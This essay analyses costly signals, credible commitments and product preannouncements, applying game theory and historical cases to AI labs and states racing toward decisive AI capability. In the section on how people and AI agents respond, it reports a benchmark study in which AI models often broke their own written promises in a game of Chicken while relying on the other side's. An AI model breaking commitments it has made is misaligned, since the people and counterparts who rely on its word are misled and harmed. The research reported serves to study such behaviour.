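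The sender incurs reducible costs at the outset but can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters has spent the money whether or not it fights, but a war will now hurt it less, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Quek finds the same logic in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, he also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. Shortly before Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The evacuation and the hospital preparations made a war less damaging for the United States, though neither did much to help it win.

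For a promise of restraint, the refund has to reward holding back instead of fighting. A deposit that a lab loses if it races would work. Once B believes the pledge, a deposit gives A the same incentives as a penalty of the same size, but nobody has to collect the money afterwards.

### An early application to AI

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* applied ideas about signaling from evolutionary game theory to AI in May 2023. That October, *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of cost to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and spending on more easily interpreted models as a reducible cost. Its installment costs included tools to account for the chips in data centers and continuing verification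 of AI systems.

The brief used these categories more loosely than Quek did. It defined a costly signal as one whose sender incurs a cost for backing down, which leaves out sunk costs, since the sender bears those either way. It also counted licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, but a license that every company must hold does little to help outsiders tell a cautious company from a reckless one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments. This matters because Spence's condition depends on what a signal costs each type of sender, and an official who misjudges that cost will misread the signal.

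One of the brief's examples was Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its chatbot, Claude. According to NDTV, Amodei later said that the company had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid starting an arms race. Anthropic lost its lead in the consumer market as a result. This was a sunk cost, and in the small game observers can't use a sunk cost to tell the two types apart if it is the same for both. But the two types may not lose the same amount from a delay, because a lab that cares above all about being first gives up more by waiting. A long delay could therefore work much like the inspection. However, a lab whose product isn't ready gives up hardly anything by waiting, and from outside it can look just like a cautious one.

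A delay also can't reassure rivals unless they know about it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.

The brief also caused trouble at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. It seemed to criticize OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report about an email, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner and said the paper had put the company at risk during a federal investigation. Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of the tension between Altman and the board, which removed him that November but reversed the decision under pressure from employees. Altman evidently thought that an outsider's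 verdict on OpenAI's conduct could hurt the company. If he was right, AI companies do face audience costs, though we can't tell from this episode how large they are.

### When the prize is a decisive advantage

The two states that Patell and Guest study face a much harder version of this problem, because no other country could resist the United States once it had a decisive advantage. Rivals that fear for their survival might start a war to stop it from gaining that advantage, so the United States would want to reassure them first.

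In the game that Patell and Guest use, State A is either restrained or aggressive and begins by sending a signal of size *m*. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. If it doesn't, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If A refrains, both sides get 0. If A exploits it, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*, and A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. The game has four versions, one for each kind of cost.

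Sunk costs fail here for the same reason as the gift to safety research. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to *c* to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to *c* + *V*<sub>D</sub>, because it would avoid the war and then exploit its advantage. With *c* = 2 and *V*<sub>D</sub> = 1, these limits are 2 and 3, as in the small game. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way. A bears either kind of cost whatever it does, so neither affects its choice once it has the advantage. Sunk costs can work in Fearon's setting because fighting is risky there. Patell and Guest argue that a decisive advantage removes that risk, and so removes the difference between types that the signal relies on.

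Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the penalty or lost deposit is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>. Even an aggressive state then prefers to keep its promise, so B has no reason to attack. Both types send the same signal, as both labs did when the penalty for racing was above 1.

Patell and Guest found that these two kinds of cost can separate the types, but only if the aggressor is unusual. Suppose an aggressive state fears that B will overtake it if it leaves its advantage unused, and that this fear costs it *r*. If *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c*, the aggressive state would rather fight a preventive war now than promise restraint and be held to it, so it doesn't pretend to be restrained. The same fear doesn't make sunk costs separate the types, because a sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would still be more than the restrained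 state would accept.

A penalty can make a promise credible only if it is as large as the temptation to break the promise, and Patell and Guest doubt that it can be. One obstacle, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger, and a penalty that looks severe now may look trivial then. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated the world might not need their cooperation. The United States would still lose the chance to prosper as a respected country, but Patell and Guest think that loss is probably too small to make the promise credible by itself. A lab that won the AI race outright would pose a smaller version of the same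 problem, because a fine that would cripple it today might by then be easy to pay.

The other obstacle is the type-shift problem. Signaling models usually assume that a sender's type is fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a restrained state becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then expects to lose *qV*<sub>B</sub> if it stays at peace and *c* if it attacks, so it stays at peace only if

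*q* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

If B thinks losing its independence would be ten times as bad as the war, it will accept a risk of at most 10%. In the small game, a Lab B with *t* = 3 would accept a risk of up to one third that A changes its mind and races, because a betrayal would hurt it much less.

The formula assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. It may not, because a penalty large enough to restrain a state that was aggressive from the start would also restrain one that became aggressive later. The change is dangerous if it produces leaders who are more tempted to exploit the advantage than those who set the penalty expected.

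All this assumes that B is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against B. The combined risk is 12.5%. If B can tolerate 10%, the United States only has to lower the last chance to 40%. A promise that holds for a limited time may also be enough if B expects to catch up.

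Some of Patell and Guest's suggestions are therefore fairly modest. The US government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over the use of force, which would raise the audience costs of breaking a promise. How the law defines conflict would matter, though. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, so a fast attack by machines might not qualify. Diplomacy is mostly cheap talk, but regular contact at least gives a rival fresh evidence about whether American intentions are changing.

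A promise of restraint can also alarm the rivals it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

### Deposits and closed-off options

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures, which they regard as speculative and, for now, politically infeasible. One is escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps a promise. In theory, the United States could deposit assets worth as much as it would gain by breaking its promise.

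A deposit restrains its owner only until it is returned, so the United States could wait for the refund and then attack. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to deposit something that the owner can still use. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

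Choosing the size of the deposit is also difficult. A sum that Congress would accept today might mean little to a country that powerful AI had made very rich. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. A country strong enough to defeat its rivals might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as an attack began, so the aggressor would have to strike the holder and its rival at the same time.

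A state could instead remove the option of breaking its promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. In the small game, this would have the same effect as a penalty above 2. Lab A would hold back whatever B did, so B would not need to guess A's type or temptation. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them even when their operators ask, as well as "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A related mechanism would automatically disable some of a country's own military or financial systems if it struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

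Convincing other countries that the option was really gone may be the hardest part. They would need to check that the known AI systems had the promised limits and that no secret systems existed without them. One inspection wouldn't be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can undo some kinds of safety training with little effort. A system that refused to help with weapons might still help build a successor that didn't refuse, or make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons. A ban broad enough to prevent all of this could block a lot of useful research.

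Another weakness of active shields is that someone has to define an attack in terms a machine can recognize. The owner would want to be able to trigger the weapon without being attacked, and the owner's enemies would want to keep it locked during a real attack. A simpler limit, such as a missile that can't operate inside certain borders, would be easier to agree on and harder to cheat.

### How people and AI agents respond

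Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). They also read that the threat had cost, or would cost, the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw one kind of cost at one level. These were the average scores.

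| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more believable than a costless one. The difference for installment costs could easily have been due to chance. Small costs made the threat more believable only when the country could recover them. For the other three kinds of small cost, average credibility fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve.

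The four scores in the first column should be about equal, because a cost of 0 is the same whether a country pays it now or later. Instead they range from 3.11 to 4.45. For every kind of cost except reducible costs, that gap is wider than the difference between the scores for costs of 0 and 10. The wording evidently had a large effect of its own, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

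Other experiments had mixed results. In earlier games that Quek ran, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information. But the receiving players backed down equally often whether or not they saw it. Political leaders may take such signals more seriously. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected their judgments of a country's resolve, as they did the public's.

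These studies mostly concern threats, where a large sunk cost can be good evidence. When a lab promises restraint, the same cost may be no evidence, since a reckless lab would pay it too. If people don't notice the difference, a reckless lab could win their trust with an expensive gesture.

AI systems may also make such judgments for companies and governments. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 1,535 invented high-stakes situations, each based on a simple two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. With six of the models, they then compared five ways of improving the results, including non-binding messages and contracts that were supposed to be binding. Without these methods, the models made the choice that was best for both sides together about 62% of the time. All five methods raised that figure, contracts by the least, at 3 percentage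 points. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended a move to each side, raised it by 31 points.

In the game of Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is a crash. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models often drove straight on when the other driver had promised to swerve, and they crashed if both did so. The contracts were only text that Cobben and colleagues had added to the prompt, so each model could break its own promise while relying on the other's. Contracts that forced drivers to swerve would have prevented these crashes.

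## Announcing capabilities and projects to rivals

A lab that promises to hold back wants its rivals to do the same. When a lab announces a new product or a leap in capability, it usually wants them to hold back rather than match it, but they may speed up instead. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved resources away from planned products to speed up its response.

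An invented example shows why a rival might give up, speed up, copy or wait. Lab B is considering a product that would cost 3 to develop. If the product works, B will earn 10 if it is the only seller and 2 if Lab A sells one too. B thinks the product has a 50% chance of working and that, if it works, there is a 50% chance A will sell one. B therefore expects to earn an average of 6 if the product works, and 3 once the chance of failure is included. That equals the development cost, so B expects to do equally well whether it develops the product or drops it.

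Now A announces that it is building the product. If B treats this only as news about A's plans and raises its estimate of the chance of competition to 80%, its expected earnings fall to 1.8 and it gives up. If A instead shows a working prototype, B makes the same change to its estimate but also learns that the product works, so its expected earnings rise to 3.6 and it goes ahead. The prototype is much stronger evidence than the announcement, but it draws in a rival that the announcement would have deterred. If the prototype also reveals how the product works, B can copy it for less than 3 and has even more reason to enter.

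B could also wait to see whether A delivers. After the prototype, going ahead at once is worth 0.6 for B. If B waits, it spends nothing in the 80% of cases where A launches, and in the other 20% it enters late as the only seller. Waiting is therefore better if a late product would earn more than 6.

### Customers who wait

A preannouncement can also hurt a rival through its customers. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studied products that become more useful as more people use them, as software often does.

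Suppose a program is worth 1 to each user for every other person who uses it. A new program will have better features worth an extra 5. The old program has four users. Four more people will need a program before the new one is ready, and a fifth will need one on launch day. Without advance notice, the four newcomers buy the old program. The fifth would then get 8 from the old program and only 5 from the new one, so nobody buys the new one. With notice, the four newcomers can wait, and on launch day all five choose the new program and get 9 each.

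For this to work, the announcement has to come before too many people have bought the old program, and people have to believe it. They must also lose little by waiting. In the example, the newcomers are better off waiting if each of them loses less than 1 from the delay, the difference between 9 and 8.

The announcement in Farrell and Saloner's model is true, so nobody is fooled, but people can still lose by it. The four original users each end up with three fellow users instead of eight. Together they lose 20, while the five newcomers gain 5, minus whatever they lose by waiting. Farrell and Saloner concluded that preannouncements could make society as a whole better or worse off.

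If customers can't tell when a product will be ready, a firm that needs two more years has a reason to promise it in six months. This misleads customers who believe the firm, at least until they learn to discount its dates. In *Vaporware*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010) treated preannouncements as cheap talk and found that a firm's concern for its reputation can make them partly informative about a product's quality.

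An announcer's own customers may stop buying too. In another paper called *Vaporware*, Bao (2008) weighed this loss against the sales that a misleading preannouncement takes from competitors. Bao found the tactic profitable only for a firm with a small enough market share and a large enough improvement to promise, whereas most earlier writers had associated it with dominant firms.

People who pay for a chatbot by the month have little reason to wait for a better one, since they can switch when it arrives. A company about to build its software around one lab's model has more reason to wait, so preannouncements probably matter more in that case.

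### Bluffing to keep a rival out

Vaporware is a preannounced product that arrives very late or never, whatever the announcer intended. Economists mostly model the deliberate kind. In Haan (2003), *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, an established firm knows whether it will have a new product in the next period, but its customers and a possible entrant don't. The entrant will earn nothing if the new product exists, but can share the market for the old one if it doesn't.

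In this model, the firm signals through how much of the old product it sells in the first period. If everyone knew whether a new product was coming, a firm with one would sell to half of its potential customers, and a firm without one would sell to 5/11 of them, or about 45%. Haan proved that no separating equilibrium exists. In the equilibrium that survives Haan's test for reasonable beliefs, both types sell to half, so the firm without a new product copies the firm with one.

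The entrant then learns nothing and has to rely on what it believed at the start. It stays out if

(chance that the firm has no new product) × (what the entrant would earn in that case) ≤ (cost of entering).

An entrant that sees a 50% chance that the firm is bluffing will stay out only if the cost of entering is at least half of what it could earn. Its estimate of the odds is right, so it isn't strictly fooled. But it will sometimes stay out of a market that it could have entered at a profit, because it can't tell when the firm is bluffing.

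Customers aren't fooled on average either, but some of them regret their purchase. The price they pay reflects the chance that nothing better is coming, so they overpay if something is. If the two outcomes are equally likely, Haan's formulas imply that customers as a group are about 6% worse off than if they knew the truth. They could gain in the longer run, because a firm that can hide a failed project has less to fear from failure and may pay for research it would otherwise have skipped.

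In *Truth or Consequences*, Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) combined a model of vaporware with data on personal computer software, and concluded that some firms had deliberately used vaporware to discourage rivals from developing similar products. Such a bluff can deter a rival only if honest firms are often late too, because otherwise the rival would see through it. The motive is therefore hard to establish from data, since a firm that bluffed and a firm that was too optimistic may miss their dates by the same amount.

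*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut 2013) explains why a firm might prefer to say nothing. An established firm and a possible entrant each have a private estimate of whether a new product would find a market. The established firm can announce that it will develop the product, and it faces no penalty for lying. As with Lab A's prototype, the announcement suggests both that the entrant would face competition, which is a reason to stay out, and that the established firm expects the product to sell, which is a reason to enter.

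Which of these matters more depends on how well the established firm can forecast demand. When few customers would put off a purchase to wait for the new product, there are two main outcomes:

- If the firm forecasts badly, its opinion of the market is worth little, so the entrant pays attention mainly to the threat. The firm announces the product whether or not it means to develop it. This is the vaporware of the title.
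- If the firm forecasts well, an announcement would tip off the entrant that the market is good. The firm keeps quiet even when it has a project under way, which Ofek and Turut call suddenware.

In either case, the entrant knows that firms with and without a project behave alike, so it relies on its own estimate of how likely the firm is to have one. A bluff deters the entrant only compared with what it would do if the firm admitted to having no plans.

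The third outcome is honesty, or trueware, which doesn't depend on anyone punishing liars. It requires a good forecaster and a large benefit from customers who wait. A firm with a real project announces it to win those customers, and accepts that the entrant will also try harder. A firm with no project prefers not to announce one, because a false announcement would convince the entrant that the market was good and leave it the customers who had held off buying, as Ofek and Turut show in their appendix.

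Ofek and Turut also let the entrant wait until the other firm's plans leak out. Depending on conditions, the entrant either waits, at the risk of entering the market late, or starts immediately without knowing those plans.

The leading AI labs probably resemble the good forecaster. They run experiments that their rivals can't see, and when one lab invests heavily in a line of research, the others can infer that it is promising. If so, a lab has good reason to keep its research plans secret, and an announced project is more likely to be real when the lab stands to win many customers by announcing it, though the lab could still drop the project later.

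### Evidence, and what silence means

A lab can let people test a capability it already has. It can withhold the results, but it can't easily fake them. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why withholding results may not help.

In the earlier example of coarse messages, a customer had to decide how heavily to rely on a model whose capability lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the lab can now prove the exact figure at no cost and wants the customer to think as highly of the model as possible. If every lab stayed silent, the customer would assume the average, 0.5, so any lab above 0.5 would do better by proving its figure. Once those labs have done so, silence implies a figure between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so labs above 0.25 prove theirs too. This continues until only the lab with the weakest model is left, and the customer treats silence as a sign of weakness.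 The customer therefore learns each model's exact capability, however much the lab would like to exaggerate, whereas with cheap talk a small bias limited the lab to two words.

The argument can fail in several ways. Proof may be expensive. If it costs the lab 0.1, a lab with capability below 0.2 does better by staying silent, because it avoids the expense and the customer assumes its capability is 0.1. Some labs may also have no test results yet. If half of them have none, and the customer can't tell which, the customer will assume a silent lab has a capability of about 0.41, so a lab with worse results can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none. Some customers may also not consider why a lab is silent.

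The most serious problem arises when a rival is listening, because every step of the argument depends on the lab wanting to look strong. A lab that expects its rivals to speed up if they learn how far it has got would rather look weak, like Ofek and Turut's good forecaster. Strong labs then keep quiet too, so a rival can't infer weakness from silence. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before it was announced, and anyone who took the company's silence for weakness during that time was wrong.

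Outsiders can test some capability claims in mathematics unusually well. For example, a lab could publish several hundred new proofs by an unreleased model, many of them in a form that a computer can check.

Outsiders can test this claim without access to the model. Finding a proof can take years, but software can check one written in a formal language, regardless of how it was found. A lab with a weak model would have to solve hundreds of research problems some other way to produce the same papers. The signal is therefore far harder to send for a lab with a weak model than for one with a strong model, as Spence's theory of signals requires.

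Still, a correct proof doesn't reveal other things a rival would want to know, such as how much computing it took and how often the model fails. A model that solved 300 problems might have tried 400 or 5,000. Readers couldn't tell which from the papers alone, and no proof checker can confirm the number tried.

Such a release would affect rivals in much the same way as Lab A's prototype. It would show that an AI model can solve these problems, which is a reason to invest in the same ability, but a finished proof reveals little about how to train a model that can find it. Rivals would therefore probably speed up their own work more than they would copy the lab's training methods.

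### When openness raises the risk

Whether rivals should know each other's strength is a separate question from whether a lab gains by revealing it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Luck determines each state's capability, and each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance one for one, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states equally.

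Two other numbers describe the race. Enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much a state minds losing to its rival when no disaster follows. Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

The effect of openness is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The table shows the chance of disaster in that case for two pairs of states, using Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 0.9.

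| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 62% | 100% |
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 37% | 0% |

When two states know they are equally capable, each gives up a little safety to get ahead of the other, until neither has any left. A leader that knows it is far ahead can maintain complete safety and still win. When states don't know their relative positions, a strong state gives up some safety in case its rival is close behind, while two equally capable states keep some because neither knows how close the race is.

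Which effect is larger overall depends on decisiveness. In the published example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is again 0.9, openness reduces the average risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is as capable as its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of a unit of safety. At 1, the same sacrifice would raise it only to 52%, because luck matters so much more. Even equally capable rivals then have little reason to risk a disaster by cutting corners.

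If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the race is at least as safe as when each knows only its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help. This result has little practical use, since a lab can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. A lab that thinks the next model mostly requires more computing power would then see the race as decisive, and news that a rival had caught up would be dangerous. The same news should worry a lab less if it thinks the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

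The historical cases are suggestive but can be interpreted in more than one way. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own missile force. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates had been wrong, it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have taken such a risky course if the Soviets had backed their claims with evidence.

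That seems doubtful, because the Soviets provided striking evidence that same month by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a separate race, in which the rivals were close and a public demonstration made the United States hurry. It launched its own satellite four months later. But the rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet long-range missile, so the launch also proved that the Soviet Union could build such a missile, though the Americans still had to guess how many it had. A lab's published proofs would have the same limitation, since each one shows that the model can succeed but not how often.

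Secrecy can prevent a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without testing any of them in public. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, and no race followed. But secrecy can also encourage a race, because a country may overestimate its rival's progress. Before the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. He later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

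A small gap between rivals may be more dangerous than no gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn how to make a technology safer before they use it. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is slightly behind will use the risky version, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up. In the extreme case of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when rivals are exactly level.

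The two models agree that a rival with no hope of winning behaves relatively safely. A lab with a wide lead may therefore make the race less intense by proving that lead. If the lead is narrow, proving it will probably make rivals hurry and perhaps cut corners. But secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found.

### Racing to announce

Firms may also compete over the announcement itself. Qi models two firms that each make their AI system better and safer by working on it longer. In the main numerical example, the first to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.4, when its model had reached 91% of the highest possible quality. With a competitor, each firm wants to release just before the other, so the release date moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second with a better product and 30% of the market. This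 happens at time 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum.

A regulator could require each firm to announce that its model is finished, stop working on it and wait a fixed period before release. Qi argues that this would backfire because firms would race to announce instead. Each would announce earlier by the full length of the wait, and the public would get worse models on the same date as before.

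This doesn't follow from Qi's own payoff formula. The wait postpones a firm's income by the same amount whether it comes first or second, and whether it announces early or late. It therefore reduces every payoff by the same percentage, and the firms still do best to announce at 0.38. Their models would be exactly as good as without the rule, and would come out later. (By Qi's measure, models released at that stage do more harm than good, so even a pure delay would help slightly.)

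If firms can keep improving their models during the wait, they do race to announce rather than to release. With a wait of 0.1, a firm that wants to release at 0.38 declares its model finished at 0.28 and keeps working. Qi expects the wait to improve quality here, but under the same formula the wait changes only the date of the announcement. Rivals and officials could also no longer assume that a model declared finished was complete.

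Firms would rush to announce inferior models and then freeze them only if announcing first brought a reward of its own before the release. Qi names this as one of the conditions for a delay to backfire, though the formula leaves it out. Such a reward may well exist in AI, where a lab can attract investors and staff with a model that no customer has used.

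## Announced projects that are later abandoned

A firm that announces a project early has more time to change its mind. If it drops the project, its rivals have to work out what the announcement meant. The firm may have been bluffing, or it may have been sincere and then run out of money, customers or electricity. If it only wanted to scare off a rival, the announcement may have worked, leaving the firm no reason to build.

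Suppose 60% of the firms that announce projects are sincere and the rest are bluffing. Sincere firms abandon 30% of their projects because circumstances change, and bluffers abandon 90%. Out of 100 projects, sincere firms then drop 18 (30% of 60) and bluffers drop 36 (90% of 40). The chance that a firm that has just abandoned a project was sincere is

18/(18 + 36) = 1/3.

After the firm abandons its first announced project, the chance that it will complete the next one falls from 46% to 30%. If it abandons that one too, the chance that it is sincere is about 14%. If it had completed the first project, the chance that it is sincere would have risen to 91%.

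These figures depend on bluffers abandoning projects much more often than sincere firms do. In a slump, sincere firms might drop 80% of their projects and bluffers 95%. One abandonment would then lower the probability that a firm is sincere only from 60% to 56%. It therefore helps to know whether other firms dropped similar projects at the same time.

A successful bluff is harder to spot, because an observer would have to find a rival that planned to enter the market and gave up after the announcement. Firms rarely publicize plans they dropped before anyone had heard of them.

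### What happened to announced paper mills

Some of the most detailed evidence on abandoned projects comes from paper mills. Christensen and Caves (1997) studied announced capacity expansions in eleven North American industries in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, using records that began in 1977. The projects were large, adding 2.6% to industry capacity on average, a figure quoted from the study by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) in *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*.

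Christensen and Caves estimated how several factors each changed the odds that a firm would abandon its project, holding the others constant. The strongest factor was whether the project had a date. Without one, the odds of abandonment were about 30 times as high, according to estimates in the paper's supplement. For example, if a project with a date had a 5% chance of being abandoned, an otherwise identical project without one would have a chance of about 60%. An undated plan could be a bluff or just a vague idea, and the estimates don't distinguish between them.

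Firms were less likely to abandon projects in fast-growing markets. Small firms announced more than their share of projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often planned mills on new sites, where more can go wrong. But they also abandoned more expansions of existing mills.

Rivals' announcements also made abandonment more likely. Each unexpected project that other firms announced in the following year raised the odds of abandonment by about a quarter, which would turn a 20% chance into 24%. If the new project was in the same region, the odds rose by more than 60%, which would turn 20% into 29%. So some firms apparently dropped their plans because of what others said they would build. Christensen and Caves compare the process to a continual auction, in which some projects win and others drop out. The rivals may have been sincere, since a mill that actually gets built is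 an even stronger reason to stay out.

This was true only in the less concentrated industries. In industries dominated by a few firms, an unexpected announcement by a rival made a firm more likely to finish its own project. Besanko and colleagues quote Christensen and Caves, who called this "some sort of race to add capacity", but don't mention that it was limited to concentrated industries.

In Besanko and colleagues' model of such races, two firms of similar size both keep building until one gets ahead, and then they remove some of the excess. They are more likely to race if their products are similar and if they can recover much of their spending by getting out later. If they can't get out, they expect a race to end in a permanent glut, so they avoid starting one. Newsprint producers could convert their machines to make other kinds of paper, and they raced. British brickmakers couldn't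 safely shut down a kiln and relight it, and they seem to have avoided racing.

AI looks more like newsprint in both respects. A few companies lead the field, and another company will often rent a data center that its intended tenant no longer wants. A lab that announces a huge data center should therefore expect its rivals to go ahead with theirs. The comparison is loose, though, because AI models differ from one another more than rolls of newsprint do.

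Rivals can also learn about the market from an abandoned project. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) examines 31 years of monthly production plans that American carmakers published up to six months ahead. When one company planned to make more cars, its rivals tended to raise their own output, and when it planned fewer, they tended to cut back. They seem to have treated the plans as news about demand. But when a strike stopped one company's production, its rivals made more cars than they had planned, because a strike is bad news for only one company. Rivals that see a lab abandon a data center also have to work out why, because they should cut back if the lab has learned that demand is weak but expand if it has only run out of money.

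### Telling the truth in order to lie later

Christensen and Caves used six measures of a firm's record of finishing projects, and none reliably predicted whether the firm would abandon the next one. They acknowledge that this was a weak test because they had no information on what the firms had done before 1977.

The theory also gives reasons to be careful about trusting a good record. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one person repeatedly decides whether to trust another, who may be a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy who wants to mislead. A lie exposes the enemy, and nobody will believe them again. An enemy may therefore tell the truth for a long time, like a double agent who passes on accurate secrets, and lie only when the lie is worth more than the trust they will lose.

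For example, suppose the two labs play the small game twice, and Lab B (with *t* = 3) thinks there is a 70% chance that Lab A is cautious. That is above the two thirds B needs, so B is willing to hold back. If a reckless A (with *t* = 5) breaks its promise in the first round, it gets 5 in that round and 2 in the next, because B no longer trusts it. If it waits until the second round to break its promise, it gets 4 and then 5. Waiting gives it a total of 9 rather than 7, so both types keep their word in the first round, and B learns nothing about A's type from seeing A do so.

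Suppose the first round matters more than the second, with payoffs *k* times as large. A reckless A gets 5*k* + 2 by cheating at once and 4*k* + 5 by waiting, so it cheats at once if *k* is more than 3. If five ordinary rounds followed instead of one, *k* would have to be more than 11.

Sobel uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts: the prospect of future dealings gives even an enemy a reason to be helpful for a while. But a lab that has kept many small promises may still break a large one. The risk is greatest near the end of a race, when the stakes are highest and the lab has little left to lose afterwards. If some reckless labs cheat early and drop out, the remaining labs will look more trustworthy than before, so trust may be highest just before a lab breaks its promise.

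Unlike a discovered lie, a single abandoned project doesn't show that a firm was bluffing, because sincere firms abandon projects too. Others may therefore still partly believe a bluffer's next announcement.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a new company that would build data centers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. By September, OpenAI (2025) was calling this a commitment. It expected to secure the full $500 billion, and 10 gigawatts of capacity, by the end of that year. (One gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 American homes.)

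The Stargate project missed its target date. More than a year after the announcement, the joint company had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to The Information's reporting, summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who would do what. OpenAI then tried to build data centers itself, but lenders refused to finance a company with such heavy losses.

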